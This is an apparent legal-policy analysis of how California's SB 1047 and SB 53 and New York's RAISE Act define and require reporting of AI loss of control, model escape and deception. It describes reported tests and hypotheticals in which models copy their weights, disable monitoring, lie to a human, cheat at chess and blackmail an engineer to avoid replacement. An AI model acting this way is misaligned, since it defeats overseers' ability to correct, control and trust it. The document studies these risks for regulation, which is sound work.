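Suppose a developer assigns an agent to speed up its training code. On Saturday, without being asked, the agent copies a covered model's weights to a rented server outside the company. At 9 a.m. on Monday, an engineer notices a large, unexplained outgoing transfer. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the engineer finds that the transfer matches the size of the weights and came from the agent's account. The 72 hours for reporting the incident probably start then, when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that it occurred. They would end at 3 p.m. on Friday, six days after the agent copied the weights.

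The case fits all the events in the list above. It would also meet the risk condition if the copy was running and could carry out serious cyberattacks. But if the company's firewall had blocked the transfer, the developer could argue that the danger had not increased, because the attempt only revealed a tendency the model already had. The Attorney General could reply that the definition does not require a completed escape, only an incident that makes harm from an escape more likely. The grammar allows both readings. The difference matters because a blocked attempt is a useful warning that comes while there is still time to act.

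Laboratory tests raise the same problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its code into the computer meant for the new version. Unlike SB 53's deception clause, SB 1047 had no exemption for behaviour that researchers deliberately provoked. A developer that saw such behaviour in a sealed test environment could still have argued that the test put nobody at risk.

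The words "other than at the request of a user" are also hard to apply to agents. An agent takes many steps that its user never mentioned, and these would be incidents if not for the condition about risk. If a user tells an agent to finish a job whatever it takes, and the agent turns off the software monitoring it, people could disagree about whether the user requested that. An attacker might also hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The bill didn't define "user", so the attacker may or may not count as one. If the attacker does, the agent's behaviour would be at a user's request, and it would be an incident only if it fell under another entry, such as failure of controls.

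"Escape" had no definition either. A model that started an unauthorised copy of itself on its developer's own servers would not clearly have escaped, though it would fit the entry on autonomous behaviour. The February version of the bill also required developers to secure a model's weights before training, including against "inadvertent release or escape". The committee cut that phrase in June, leaving a duty to prevent unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. Developers would still have had to report some escapes.

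### Models that build other models

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that people could ask a sufficiently advanced AI system to create its own successor. A misaligned system might pass on its faults or weaken its successor's safeguards, and tests that cover only what the first system does directly could miss this.

SB 1047 addressed models that build other models in one item of the required contents of a safety and security protocol. The developer had to describe in detail how its testing procedure dealt with the possibility that a covered model or derivative could be used to "make post-training modifications or create another covered model" in a way that might cause or materially enable a critical harm. The item is not in the February draft but appears in the 16 April version, where the item after it has a new number, so the drafters probably inserted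 it then. Few people seem to have noticed it. In June, committee staff summarised the bill in 26 numbered points without mentioning this requirement, although it is in the full text at the end of their analysis.

Suppose a company plans to train model A and later use it to write the training code and choose the training data for model B. SB 1047 would have required the company to explain in its protocol, before training A, how it would test for this. The company might have A train a small model and check the result for hidden behaviour nobody asked for, or test whether A could strip the safeguards from a copy of itself. The bill didn't prescribe particular tests or a result that A had to achieve. If the tests went badly, what the company had to do next would have depended on its general duty of reasonable care and the ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

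The August amendments made the timing more workable. The June text had required the protocol to identify specific tests and results before training. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener changed this because testing can be iterative and developers might not be able to specify everything at the start. The final text required the developer to describe a testing procedure before training, and to record the actual tests before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond its own training and evaluation. Using one model to build another seems to be such a use, since it is not part of training or evaluating the first model. If so, the company would have had to assess the first model for critical harm before using it to build the second, even if it never released the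 first.

One of the requirement's two gaps was that the part about creating models applied only to the creation of "another covered model". If a covered model built a specialised hacking model for $20 million, the new model would fall below the $100 million cost threshold, so this part would not apply. The part about post-training modifications would not apply either, because it concerned changes to covered models and their derivatives. The developer would have to rely on its broader duty to test whether the original model could cause or enable a critical harm.

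The other was "can be used to", which implies that a person is using the model. The June amendments had removed similar wording elsewhere in the bill, but it stayed here. A developer could have argued that it only had to test what people could do with A, not whether A would interfere with B unprompted. That reading would have been strained, since the bill covered autonomous crime, but the text didn't rule it out. The bill also didn't specify how much of the work a model had to do to count as having created another. Writing a few scripts for human engineers presumably wouldn't be enough, while designing and running the whole training process would.

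### What became of the shutdown requirement

The February 2024 version of the bill explicitly allowed courts to order the full shutdown of a covered model or the deletion of the model and its weights. Deletion was more severe, because a developer can restart a model it has only shut down. Courts could order deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Wiener's August amendments removed both names. Calvin described this as part of simplifying the injunction rules to bring them closer to existing California law, which allows injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The enrolled bill still allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a judge could probably have ordered a shutdown anyway. The bill also still required developers to build a shutdown capability, so they would have had the means to comply.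 The change probably affected how developers saw the bill more than what a court could do in an emergency.

Another of the August changes restricted lawsuits by the Attorney General, but less than Brookings describes. Brookings says it barred them until critical harm had happened or was imminent. The enrolled text attaches such a condition to the penalties based on training cost, but not to injunctions, which it lists separately. The state could therefore have asked a court to make a developer build a missing off switch before any harm occurred, provided it could show a threat of irreparable injury.

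Wiener's later bill, SB 53, did not include SB 1047's shutdown requirement. In July 2025 the Assembly privacy committee proposed a much weaker version, and Wiener agreed to it. A large developer's published protocol would have had to say whether the developer could "promptly shut down copies of foundation models owned and controlled by" it. Committee staff stressed that, unlike SB 1047, SB 53 would require only this disclosure, not the ability itself. They limited the provision to models under the developer's control because nobody can fully shut down a model whose weights are public.

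A developer could have complied by writing that it had no such ability. But customers, journalists and legislators could have seen that answer and compared it with other companies' answers, and the bill barred materially false statements about how a developer managed catastrophic risk. The disclosure would also have taken little effort, since a company that runs a model on its own servers presumably knows whether it can turn the model off.

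Legislators dropped the disclosure between July and September 2025, so the enacted law does not include even that. Newsom revived the idea of an off switch in his September 2026 executive order, but only as a subject for recommendations.

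## How loss of control came to be named in SB 53

California bills often begin with findings, in which the legislature explains why it wants a law. Findings create no duties, but courts sometimes consult them when a law's wording is unclear. SB 53's findings may therefore help courts interpret "loss of control", which the law does not define.

SB 1047's findings came close to naming loss of control. In AGORA's copy of the enrolled bill, the legislature declared that AI development "not properly subject to human controls" might threaten public safety. The sentence is about what people might use AI to create, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons, rather than models that nobody can stop. The findings did not mention crimes by unsupervised models or the escape of model weights, though the bill covered both.

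SB 53's findings, in AGORA's copy of the enacted law, refer to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Hacking and biological attacks are malicious uses, which leaves loss of control as the example of a malfunction. The legislature worded the finding cautiously, writing that "there is concern" about such risks if developers fail to take reasonable precautions.

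| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and calls for a law based on evidence |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 as a one-sentence statement of intent |
| January 2025 | The first International AI Safety Report classes loss of control as a malfunction |
| 27 February 2025 | SB 53 becomes a whistleblower bill and gains a clause on models evading control |
| March 2025 | The governor's Working Group publishes a draft report |
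| 17 June 2025 | The Working Group publishes its final report |
| 8 July 2025 | SB 53 becomes a disclosure bill, with "loss of control" as a type of reportable incident |
| Between mid-July and 5 September 2025 | Legislators apparently add the findings that name loss of control |

### What the veto asked for

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted much of Newsom's veto message in its July 2025 analysis of SB 53. Newsom argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to the basic functions of a large system.

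Newsom's other complaint was that the bill was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which roughly means evidence of what the systems can do and how quickly that is changing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state had to act before a major catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

None of these objections was specifically about the clauses on a model acting on its own. The rules Newsom preferred, based on how people use AI, are poorly suited to loss of control. A model could evade oversight on its developer's own computers before anyone uses it in a hospital or a bank, and its intended purpose may not matter much. The demand for evidence was a more serious problem for anyone who wanted the next bill to cover loss of control, because no such catastrophe had happened and the experiments were few and recent.

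Committee staff answered the demand for evidence partly by citing the first International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts from 30 countries wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report describes an "evidence dilemma": rules based on limited evidence may prove useless, but if policymakers wait for better evidence and AI suddenly becomes more capable, it may be too late to prevent harm.

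The experts sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses and dependence on a few companies. Malfunctions are harms a model causes even when people use it as intended, so the category includes false statements and bias as well as loss of control. SB 53's findings use the first two categories and leave out systemic risks. The label "malfunction" is a little too narrow for loss of control, because misuse can also cause it. The label probably has little legal effect, since the findings don't limit the law's definitions.

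### The evasion clause came before the Working Group's report

Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models in September 2024, and Wiener tied SB 53 to the group from the start. The version introduced on 7 January 2025, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025), contained a single sentence declaring an intent to pass safeguards for frontier models and build the state's capacity to use AI, possibly drawing on the group's findings. It did not mention models evading control.

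The clause on evading control appears in the next version of the bill. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) reproduces a copy collected on 5 March, and LegiScan lists only one amendment before that date, on 27 February. The clause therefore predates the Working Group's draft report, which came out in March, and predates the final report by more than three months. The drafters could not have taken the clause from the report unless they saw the group's work early, and nothing in the bill's history suggests that they did.

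The February version protected whistleblowers at companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train a model. An employee could tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or a responsible colleague that the company's activities posed a "critical risk", and the company could not retaliate if the employee had reasonable cause to believe it. A critical risk was a foreseeable and material risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through one of four routes:

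- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack
- a model committing what would be a crime if a human did it, with limited human intervention
- a model "evading the control of its developer or user"

Suppose an engineer at an AI company sees in its logs that a model has repeatedly turned off the software monitoring it while working on a power company's systems. Under this version, the engineer could have reported it with reasonable cause to believe it risked a disaster, without being sure that one would follow. The AI company would not have had to test for such behaviour or report it. Loss of control thus entered SB 53 as something employees might need to warn people about. Whistleblower protection suits the subject because people outside the company may have no other way of learning that a model has evaded its controls.

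The opening summary of the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis of SB 53 listed evasion of "oversight and control" alongside weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. The committee approved the bill 13–0 on 8 April, having received no opposition in time for the hearing.

AGORA's *Illinois HB 3506 (AI Safety and Security Protocol Act)* (2025) reproduces a bill with the same wording, which Representative Daniel Didech introduced in Illinois on 18 February, nine days before the SB 53 amendment. Both define critical risk with the same four routes, the same thresholds for deaths and damage, and the same words about a model evading the control of its developer or user. Besides protecting whistleblowers, the Illinois bill would have required developers to publish safety protocols and hire outside auditors.

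Both bills seem to descend from SB 1047. Each defines "employee" to include certain advisers who work on the risk of "critical harm from covered models", but neither defines a critical harm or a covered model. Those terms come from SB 1047, and the drafters apparently left them in by mistake. The Illinois bill also repeats SB 1047's finding about human controls almost word for word. It then adds a finding that models without proper human controls might cause serious harm "with limited human intervention". This fills the gap in SB 1047's findings, so at least one drafter seems to have noticed it by February 2025.

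It is unclear who wrote the shared text. President Biden's 2023 executive order had already mentioned evasion of human control, which the February 2025 bills listed alongside autonomous crime.

### What the Working Group added

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the Working Group. The group took public comments on its March draft, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The Office of the Governor of California (2025) released the final version on 17 June.

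*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended that companies disclose more about risks and safeguards, that outsiders help assess models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also proposed a system for reporting harmful events, with reporting mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The report did not endorse a particular bill.

The group drew one of its arguments from the history of tobacco. Cigarette companies knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it, and AI companies likewise know more than anyone else about the risks of their own models. The comparison especially suits loss of control, which can happen before outsiders have access to a model. In a passage that committee staff quoted in September, the group warned that sufficiently capable systems might learn to deceive people and get around oversight. It concluded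 that oversight should cover companies' internal testing as well as what their models produce for the public.

The final report was firmer about the evidence than the draft had been. A press release from Wiener's office quotes the report's statement that evidence for loss-of-control concerns had grown since March. But Bommasani and colleagues described the behaviour seen so far as "currently benign", though they thought it might foreshadow future harm and make the risk of losing control harder to measure.

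The group advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. In their July analysis, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied this test to each of the dangerous capabilities in SB 53 and wrote that all of these capabilities would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. This is reasonable for building a pathogen or planning a large cyberattack, but it makes little sense for evading a developer's control, which no expert could have done on a model's behalf before there were models. The staff also gave a better reason, which was that frontier models can act with little or no human prompting and so might evade control in ways that earlier technology could not.

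The report is probably the source of the words "loss of control" in the law, although it came too late to explain the evasion clause. The Senate floor analysis of September 2025 includes a letter in which the bill's sponsors quote the report's list of risks: "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". SB 53's findings list the same risks in the same order, and a separate finding cites the report by name. The findings also seem to have been added late. The committee's July summary of the bill does not mention any, while the September summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection begins with them. The first known use of "loss of control" in the bill's operative text, as a type of reportable incident, came exactly three weeks after the report.

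The sponsors' letter quotes the report's finding of "unclear but growing evidence" for these risks. Wiener's statement, in the same document, omits "unclear" and refers only to "growing evidence".

The report's authorship may have mattered as much as its content. Newsom had picked the group, and Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly for lack of evidence, and he would have found it awkward to give the same reason for rejecting a bill that cited his own experts. This is an inference, since he could still have objected to how the bill used their work.

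### The experiments that legislators read about

The Assembly privacy committee's July and September analyses both give legislators five examples under the heading "Loss of control". The oldest is the boat-racing program that drove in circles to collect points. OpenAI reported in 2016 that the program scored about 20 percent more on average than human players. Committee staff compared the example to Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. But the program's developers could stop the game at any time, so they had not lost control of it.

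The next example comes from tests of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Outside testers from the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could gain resources and copy itself without help. When it needed to pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots, it tried to hire a person through the odd-job site TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 claimed to be a human with poor eyesight. The committee's account leaves out the testers' overall conclusion, which OpenAI published in the same document. They found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown in the real world.

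Staff also cited the experiment in which a model due for replacement copied itself into its successor's place, from a December 2024 paper by Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. They tested six models in situations where deceiving people or getting around oversight would help the model reach a goal, and five did so in at least one situation. In most of the tests, the researchers had told the model to pursue its goal single-mindedly, so the results are better evidence of what models can do under pressure than of what they would do unprompted.

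In the chess study, Palisade Research had models play against a much stronger chess program. According to *Time*, which the committee cited, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 percent. They did so by tampering with the game. As in the boat race, the models pursued the goal they had been given in a way their users had not intended, but they were not trying to stop anybody from controlling them.

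Staff called the last example "even more troubling". Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it emails indicating that the company would soon replace it with another model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. According to the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, Claude did so 84 percent of the time even when the emails described the new model as more capable and as sharing Claude's values.

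In July, committee staff wrote that the model in this test "blackmailed the engineer". In September, they wrote that it "indicated an intent to blackmail the engineer", which is more careful but still doesn't make clear that the engineer was fictional.

Only the replacement and blackmail tests involve a model resisting the people responsible for it, and only the replacement test clearly involves an attempt to evade their control. The blackmail test came too late to have inspired the evasion clause, which was already three months old, but it may have made legislators more willing to keep the clause.

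### How far staged tests can support a law

The obvious objection to this evidence is that researchers staged it. Anthropic designed its scenario to leave the model few choices except blackmail or accepting replacement, and reported in the system card that Claude Opus 4 preferred to protect itself ethically when it could, such as by pleading with managers. A figure like 84 percent therefore describes one unusual situation and cannot be used to estimate how often a model would blackmail someone at an ordinary company.

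Defenders of such tests can reply that safety engineers always stage accidents rather than wait for real ones. That is fair, but engineers who crash a car at 40 miles an hour know roughly how often real cars crash at that speed. In 2025 nobody had a comparable figure for how often a working model would face replacement while having access to an engineer's personal secrets.

Committee staff acknowledged that the behaviour had appeared in research settings and that experts disagreed considerably about the danger of rogue or deceptive AI, partly because the body of evidence was "small, albeit growing". Elsewhere in the analysis, they described loss of control as one of the "less-established" and "more speculative" risks. They still thought the experiments raised substantial concerns about models that act more independently in less controlled settings.

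Evidence of this kind justifies a duty to disclose better than it justifies a ban. If the fears turn out to be exaggerated, a disclosure rule will have wasted some staff time on reports, whereas a ban might have kept a useful model off the market. Disclosure can also produce the missing evidence. SB 53's sponsors made this argument in their letter, writing that the bill aimed to address these risks and "gather more evidence about" them. Disclosure can do this only if the law's reporting rules cover the most informative events, including ones in which nobody was hurt.

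Later work has made staged tests, like those legislators read about in 2025, harder to interpret. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so a clean result is now less reassuring. It may also treat an implausible scenario as fiction and behave worse. The 2026 hacks involving OpenAI that Pho reported on were real, so staged tests are no longer the only evidence.

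## SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk: unsupervised crime and evading control

Most of SB 53's duties depend on its definition of "catastrophic risk". A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages these risks, and must not mislead the public about them. The developer can leave a danger out of its framework if the definition doesn't cover it.

The enacted text, in AGORA's copy, covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer will materially contribute to large-scale harm by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The harm has to reach one of two thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

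- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

A risk must meet both the scale test and the conduct test to count as catastrophic. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, which describes a New York law with the same definition, lists the scale of harm and the kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough. A reader could conclude that a model's escape is a catastrophic risk even if the model could not hurt anyone.

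### How likely and how large the harm must be

SB 53 doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", and it sets no minimum probability. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes that the same words in New York's law give companies flexibility. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 2,000 chance each year that its model will cause an incident that kills 60 people. It might call the risk immaterial because the chance is small, or material because of the number of deaths. The text supports either answer, and the company makes the first judgement because developers write their own thresholds.

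Testing affects which risks are foreseeable. Once a company's own tests have shown a model disabling its monitoring software, the company can hardly argue that the risk was unforeseeable. A company that never ran the test has a better argument, at least until other companies publish similar results.

The developer's activities need only "materially contribute" to the harm, so a theft could count even if the bank's weak passwords also helped the model. The February 2025 version in AGORA's copy was stricter, requiring that the developer's activities "result in" the harm. That version also listed development, storage and deployment but not "use". Adding "use" makes clear that the definition covers a model that a developer runs only for its own purposes, because "deploy" in SB 53 means making a model available to somebody else.

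The thresholds for casualties and property damage are separate, so an incident that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither. Property can be "tangible or intangible", which should include cryptocurrency and trade secrets, but a fall in the value of equity does not count. Without that exception, a harmless escape could meet the property threshold if the developer announced that it had lost control of a model and its shares then lost more than $1 billion in value. Stolen shares would presumably still count, since their owner has lost the shares themselves.

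The definition also excludes risks from publicly accessible information, from software combinations to which the frontier model did not materially contribute, and from lawful activity of the federal government. The exclusion for information has little effect on a model acting alone, because the damage comes from what the model does. The exclusion for software adds almost nothing, because the definition already requires material contribution. The text doesn't make clear whether the federal exclusion would cover a model that stopped obeying its operators while working for a military agency. The agency's own activity might be lawful, but the danger would come from the model's departure from that activity.

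### Crimes without meaningful oversight

The autonomous-crime clause applies only if there was no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. A developer could therefore try to defeat the clause by showing that any one of the three was present and meaningful. Suppose an agent asks a night operator to approve 900 payments in an eight-hour shift, one every 32 seconds. Even if the operator approved every payment, a court could reasonably find that the oversight was not meaningful.

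Like SB 1047's clause, SB 53's clause on unsupervised crime compares the model's conduct with a human's but doesn't specify the human's state of mind. The sensible reading is again to assume the human has whatever state of mind the crime requires, since otherwise the listed crimes would cover almost nothing a model could do.

The clause includes "theft by false pretense", which means getting people to hand over property by lying to them, so it would cover an agent that ran investment scams as well as one that broke into accounts. It does not mention arson or vandalism. If an unsupervised agent set fire to a warehouse and destroyed $2 billion of goods without hurting anyone, the clause probably would not apply unless the agent started the fire through a cyberattack, a term SB 53 does not define.

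### What the evasion clause adds

The evasion clause does not require a crime or an absence of oversight. Suppose a model runs a chemical plant and has orders to keep output high. The operators see the pressure rising in a tank and tell the model to stop production, but the model has rewritten the control software so that the order has no effect. The tank bursts and seriously injures 70 people. The autonomous-crime clause might well not apply, because the operators were watching throughout and it is doubtful that a human who did the same would be guilty of murder or assault. The evasion clause would apply, because the model evaded its user's control and more than 50 people were seriously injured.

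The same clause would not apply if the tank had held, however alarming the model's behaviour, because SB 53 treats evasion as a possible cause of catastrophe and not as a catastrophe in itself. This keeps minor cases out of the definition, such as an agent that ignores an instruction to stop searching the web. It also requires developers to judge the consequences of an escape, which are much harder to test than whether a model tries to escape.

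"Evading" usually suggests that the model does something to get away. If a stop button failed because of a loose cable, people would have lost control of the model, but it would be odd to say the model had evaded them. SB 53 uses "loss of control" elsewhere, in its list of reportable incidents, and courts usually presume that a legislature means different things by different phrases. The bill's 8 July 2025 version gives this reading some support. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that version required developers to describe how they tested for risks from "malfunctions, misuse, and foundation models evading the control" of the developer or user. The drafters seem to have distinguished evasion from ordinary malfunctions.

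Many readers treat "evading control" and "loss of control" as equivalent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, summarises the evasion clause as "loss of control". That is adequate shorthand, but it makes the clause sound broader than it may be. A developer that took "evading" to require some kind of strategy by the model could leave simple off-switch failures out of its assessment of this clause.

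"Control" could mean the ability to stop a model, to direct what it does, or, most broadly, to keep it within set limits. A non-lawyer commenting on a similar federal bill in *Congress moves at tech pace* interpreted the bill to mean that a model evades its developer's control whenever it breaks out of its testing sandbox, a sealed-off environment for experiments. If "control" in SB 53 is that broad, models will meet the conduct test fairly often, and the thresholds for deaths and damage will be almost the only limits on the clause.

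The words "or user" extend the clause to a model that evades the control of the business running it but not of its developer, as in the chemical plant example. They also matter for models with published weights, because the developer may have no control left to evade, while the person who downloaded the model does.

The same words make the clause cover some misuse. If a criminal ordered a model to get past its developer's monitoring and then used it to cause a disaster, the model would have evaded its developer's control while remaining under its user's. The clause requires the model to evade the control of only one of them.

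Developers and users can also want different things. A model operating a dam might refuse an order to open the gates because its developer trained it to reject commands that look dangerous, and the resulting flood might do $1.5 billion of damage. The user could not direct the model, but the model was doing what its developer intended. Refusing an order openly is probably not "evading" control, though SB 53 does not rule it out. *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill dated July 2026, refers to "a user of such model", which makes it clearer that evading any one user is enough but doesn't resolve the conflict between developer and user.

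### What changed between July and September 2025

The 8 July version of SB 53 put these kinds of conduct in a separate definition of "dangerous capability". Legislators later merged that definition into the one for catastrophic risk and changed much of the wording.

| Element | Version of 8 July 2025 | Enacted law | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 | Wider |
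| Property | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, tangible or intangible property, except falls in the value of equity | Clearer, with one exclusion |
| Events that count together | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "single incident" | Narrower |
| Human role in autonomous crime | "limited human intervention" | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Narrower |
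| Crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony | Murder, assault, extortion or theft | Mostly narrower |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting in one | Conducting one without meaningful human oversight | Narrower |
| Evasion of control | By any foundation model of a large developer | By a frontier model | Same test, fewer models |
| Exclusions for information, other software and federal activity | None | All three | Narrower |

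The lower casualty threshold is the main change that widened the law. Under the old threshold, the accident at the chemical plant would not have counted. Wiener agreed to the change at the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 16 July. Staff listed it among "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments" and gave no reason for it, although they wrote in the same analysis that a high threshold of 100 people would capture "only the most dire situations".

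The new list of crimes is shorter, and the crimes added to it changed little. Murder was already a serious felony, so naming it only kept it in the law when that broader category was removed. Adding assault may have expanded the list slightly, since simple assault is not a felony in California. Removing the broader category dropped arson, among other crimes.

The text that Wiener and the committee agreed on in July still had "limited human intervention", so one of the two later amendments in LegiScan's record, on 2 and 5 September, probably introduced "no meaningful". In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and gave the refined definitions as an example. It did not say who had asked for which words.

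The change to the cyberattack clause was probably the most important one for misuse. The July version of the definition would have covered a hacker who used a model to help shut down a power grid. The enacted version might not cover the same attack, because a human was directing the model. SB 53's findings still name "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a catastrophic risk, which seems broader than the definition. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that several companies had discovered people using their models for offensive cyberattacks. Similar attacks on a much larger scale would meet the definition only if the people behind them had left the model mostly unsupervised.

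As a result, the cyberattack and autonomous-crime provisions now cover only models acting largely alone, while the weapons provision covers help given to people. The July version was more evenly divided between models used as tools and models acting on their own. The test in the evasion clause stayed the same, but the clause applied to fewer models.

SB 53's whistleblower rules, in the Labor Code, repeat the definition but refer to a "foundation model" instead of a "frontier model", so the model itself does not have to meet a computing threshold. An employee who assesses such risks at a frontier developer could therefore be protected for reporting that one of the company's smaller models might evade control and cause a disaster, even though the company's published framework need not cover that model.

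### Three cases

Suppose an agent built on a frontier model manages a large company's cash. With nobody checking its work, it transfers $1.2 billion to accounts it opened under false names. This would be theft if a human did it, there is no meaningful oversight, and the loss from a single incident is above $1 billion. If the developer could have foreseen a material risk of this, that risk was a catastrophic risk under SB 53, whether or not anyone lost control of the agent in a broader sense.

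In another case, an agent steals $3 million from each of 400 companies over eight months. The total is again $1.2 billion, but each theft is only 0.3 percent of the threshold. The July text would almost certainly have covered this as a "scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted text covers it only if the 400 thefts are a "single incident".

The developer could argue that the legislature removed the words that would have counted the thefts together, and courts often take such a deletion seriously. The Attorney General could reply that one agent carried out one plan, and that courts must construe SB 53 "liberally" to achieve its purposes. The developer seems to have the better argument if the agent broke into each company separately, but the Attorney General's case would be much stronger if the agent broke once into a payment system that all 400 used. The single-incident limit is poorly suited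 to a capable agent trying to avoid detection, which would have good reason to steal small amounts slowly.

Finally, suppose a model copies its weights to a rented server without permission. Staff find the copy two days later and delete it before it does anything. The model has probably evaded its developer's control, but nobody has died or lost property, so no catastrophe has occurred under SB 53.

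The escape may still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, since the definition covers harm that might happen as well as harm that has happened. If the copy could have attacked hospitals or stolen on a large scale, the developer would have trouble leaving that possibility out of its next assessment. But the developer could reasonably conclude that the risk was not material if the model was too weak to do much outside the company.

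If the copy posts the weights on a public website, the developer might lose a trade secret worth more than $1 billion. Trade secrets are intangible property, and SB 53 does not require that the property belong to someone other than the developer. Read literally, the definition could cover an escape that hurt only the developer, though a court might doubt that the legislature meant this.

### Comparison with SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

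SB 53's autonomous-crime clause is narrower than SB 1047's in most respects. It requires a more complete lack of oversight, covers only cyberattacks and four types of crime, and has twice the damage threshold. The $600 million theft by a bank's unsupervised agent, a critical harm under SB 1047, would fall $400 million short of SB 53's threshold. SB 1047 also expressly covered soliciting and aiding a crime. This difference probably matters less, because California law generally treats someone who hires a killer as guilty of the murder itself.

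The evasion clause has no equivalent in SB 1047's list of critical harms. SB 1047 dealt with escape in its reporting rules and had a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. SB 53 has no catch-all, but its evasion clause covers some of the same harms, since it applies to disasters of any kind that a model causes by evading control. SB 53 would cover the warehouse fire if the agent had first disabled its user's ability to stop it.

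The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used a different test. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it concerned "critical harm" and required that the harm be a probable consequence of the developer's conduct, that this conduct be a substantial factor in the harm, and that nobody could reasonably have prevented the harm in another way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators. She signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

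New York's amended act, *S. 8828*, copies SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including "no meaningful" oversight, the four crimes, the single-incident requirement and the evasion clause, so developers face the same test in both states. Wiley's summary adds a condition that the evasion must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but in the bill that phrase is part of the rule on reporting deceptive models.

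The surrounding text differs slightly. SB 53's findings give loss of control as an example of a catastrophic risk, whereas New York's matching finding mentions "catastrophic risks" without giving examples. New York's act also states that a large developer may argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm, and SB 53 has no such provision.

New York may find it easier than California to clarify what "evading" means. Its new AI office must recommend any needed updates to the act in annual reports starting in 2028, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. Developers will therefore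 have to interpret the evasion clause themselves unless a court or the legislature clarifies it.

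## SB 53's duty to report loss of control and deception

SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell the state when certain things have gone wrong. AGORA's copy of the enacted law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changing or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk becomes reality
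- loss of control "causing death or bodily injury"
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, subject to further conditions

Every frontier developer has this duty, but only large ones face a fine for failing to report, according to the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

These entries require very different amounts of harm. The one on catastrophic risk seems to require more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses. The one on loss of control requires only one injured person, and the injury need not be serious. If a frontier model running a warehouse robot ignored every stop command and the robot broke a worker's finger, the developer would have to report the incident.

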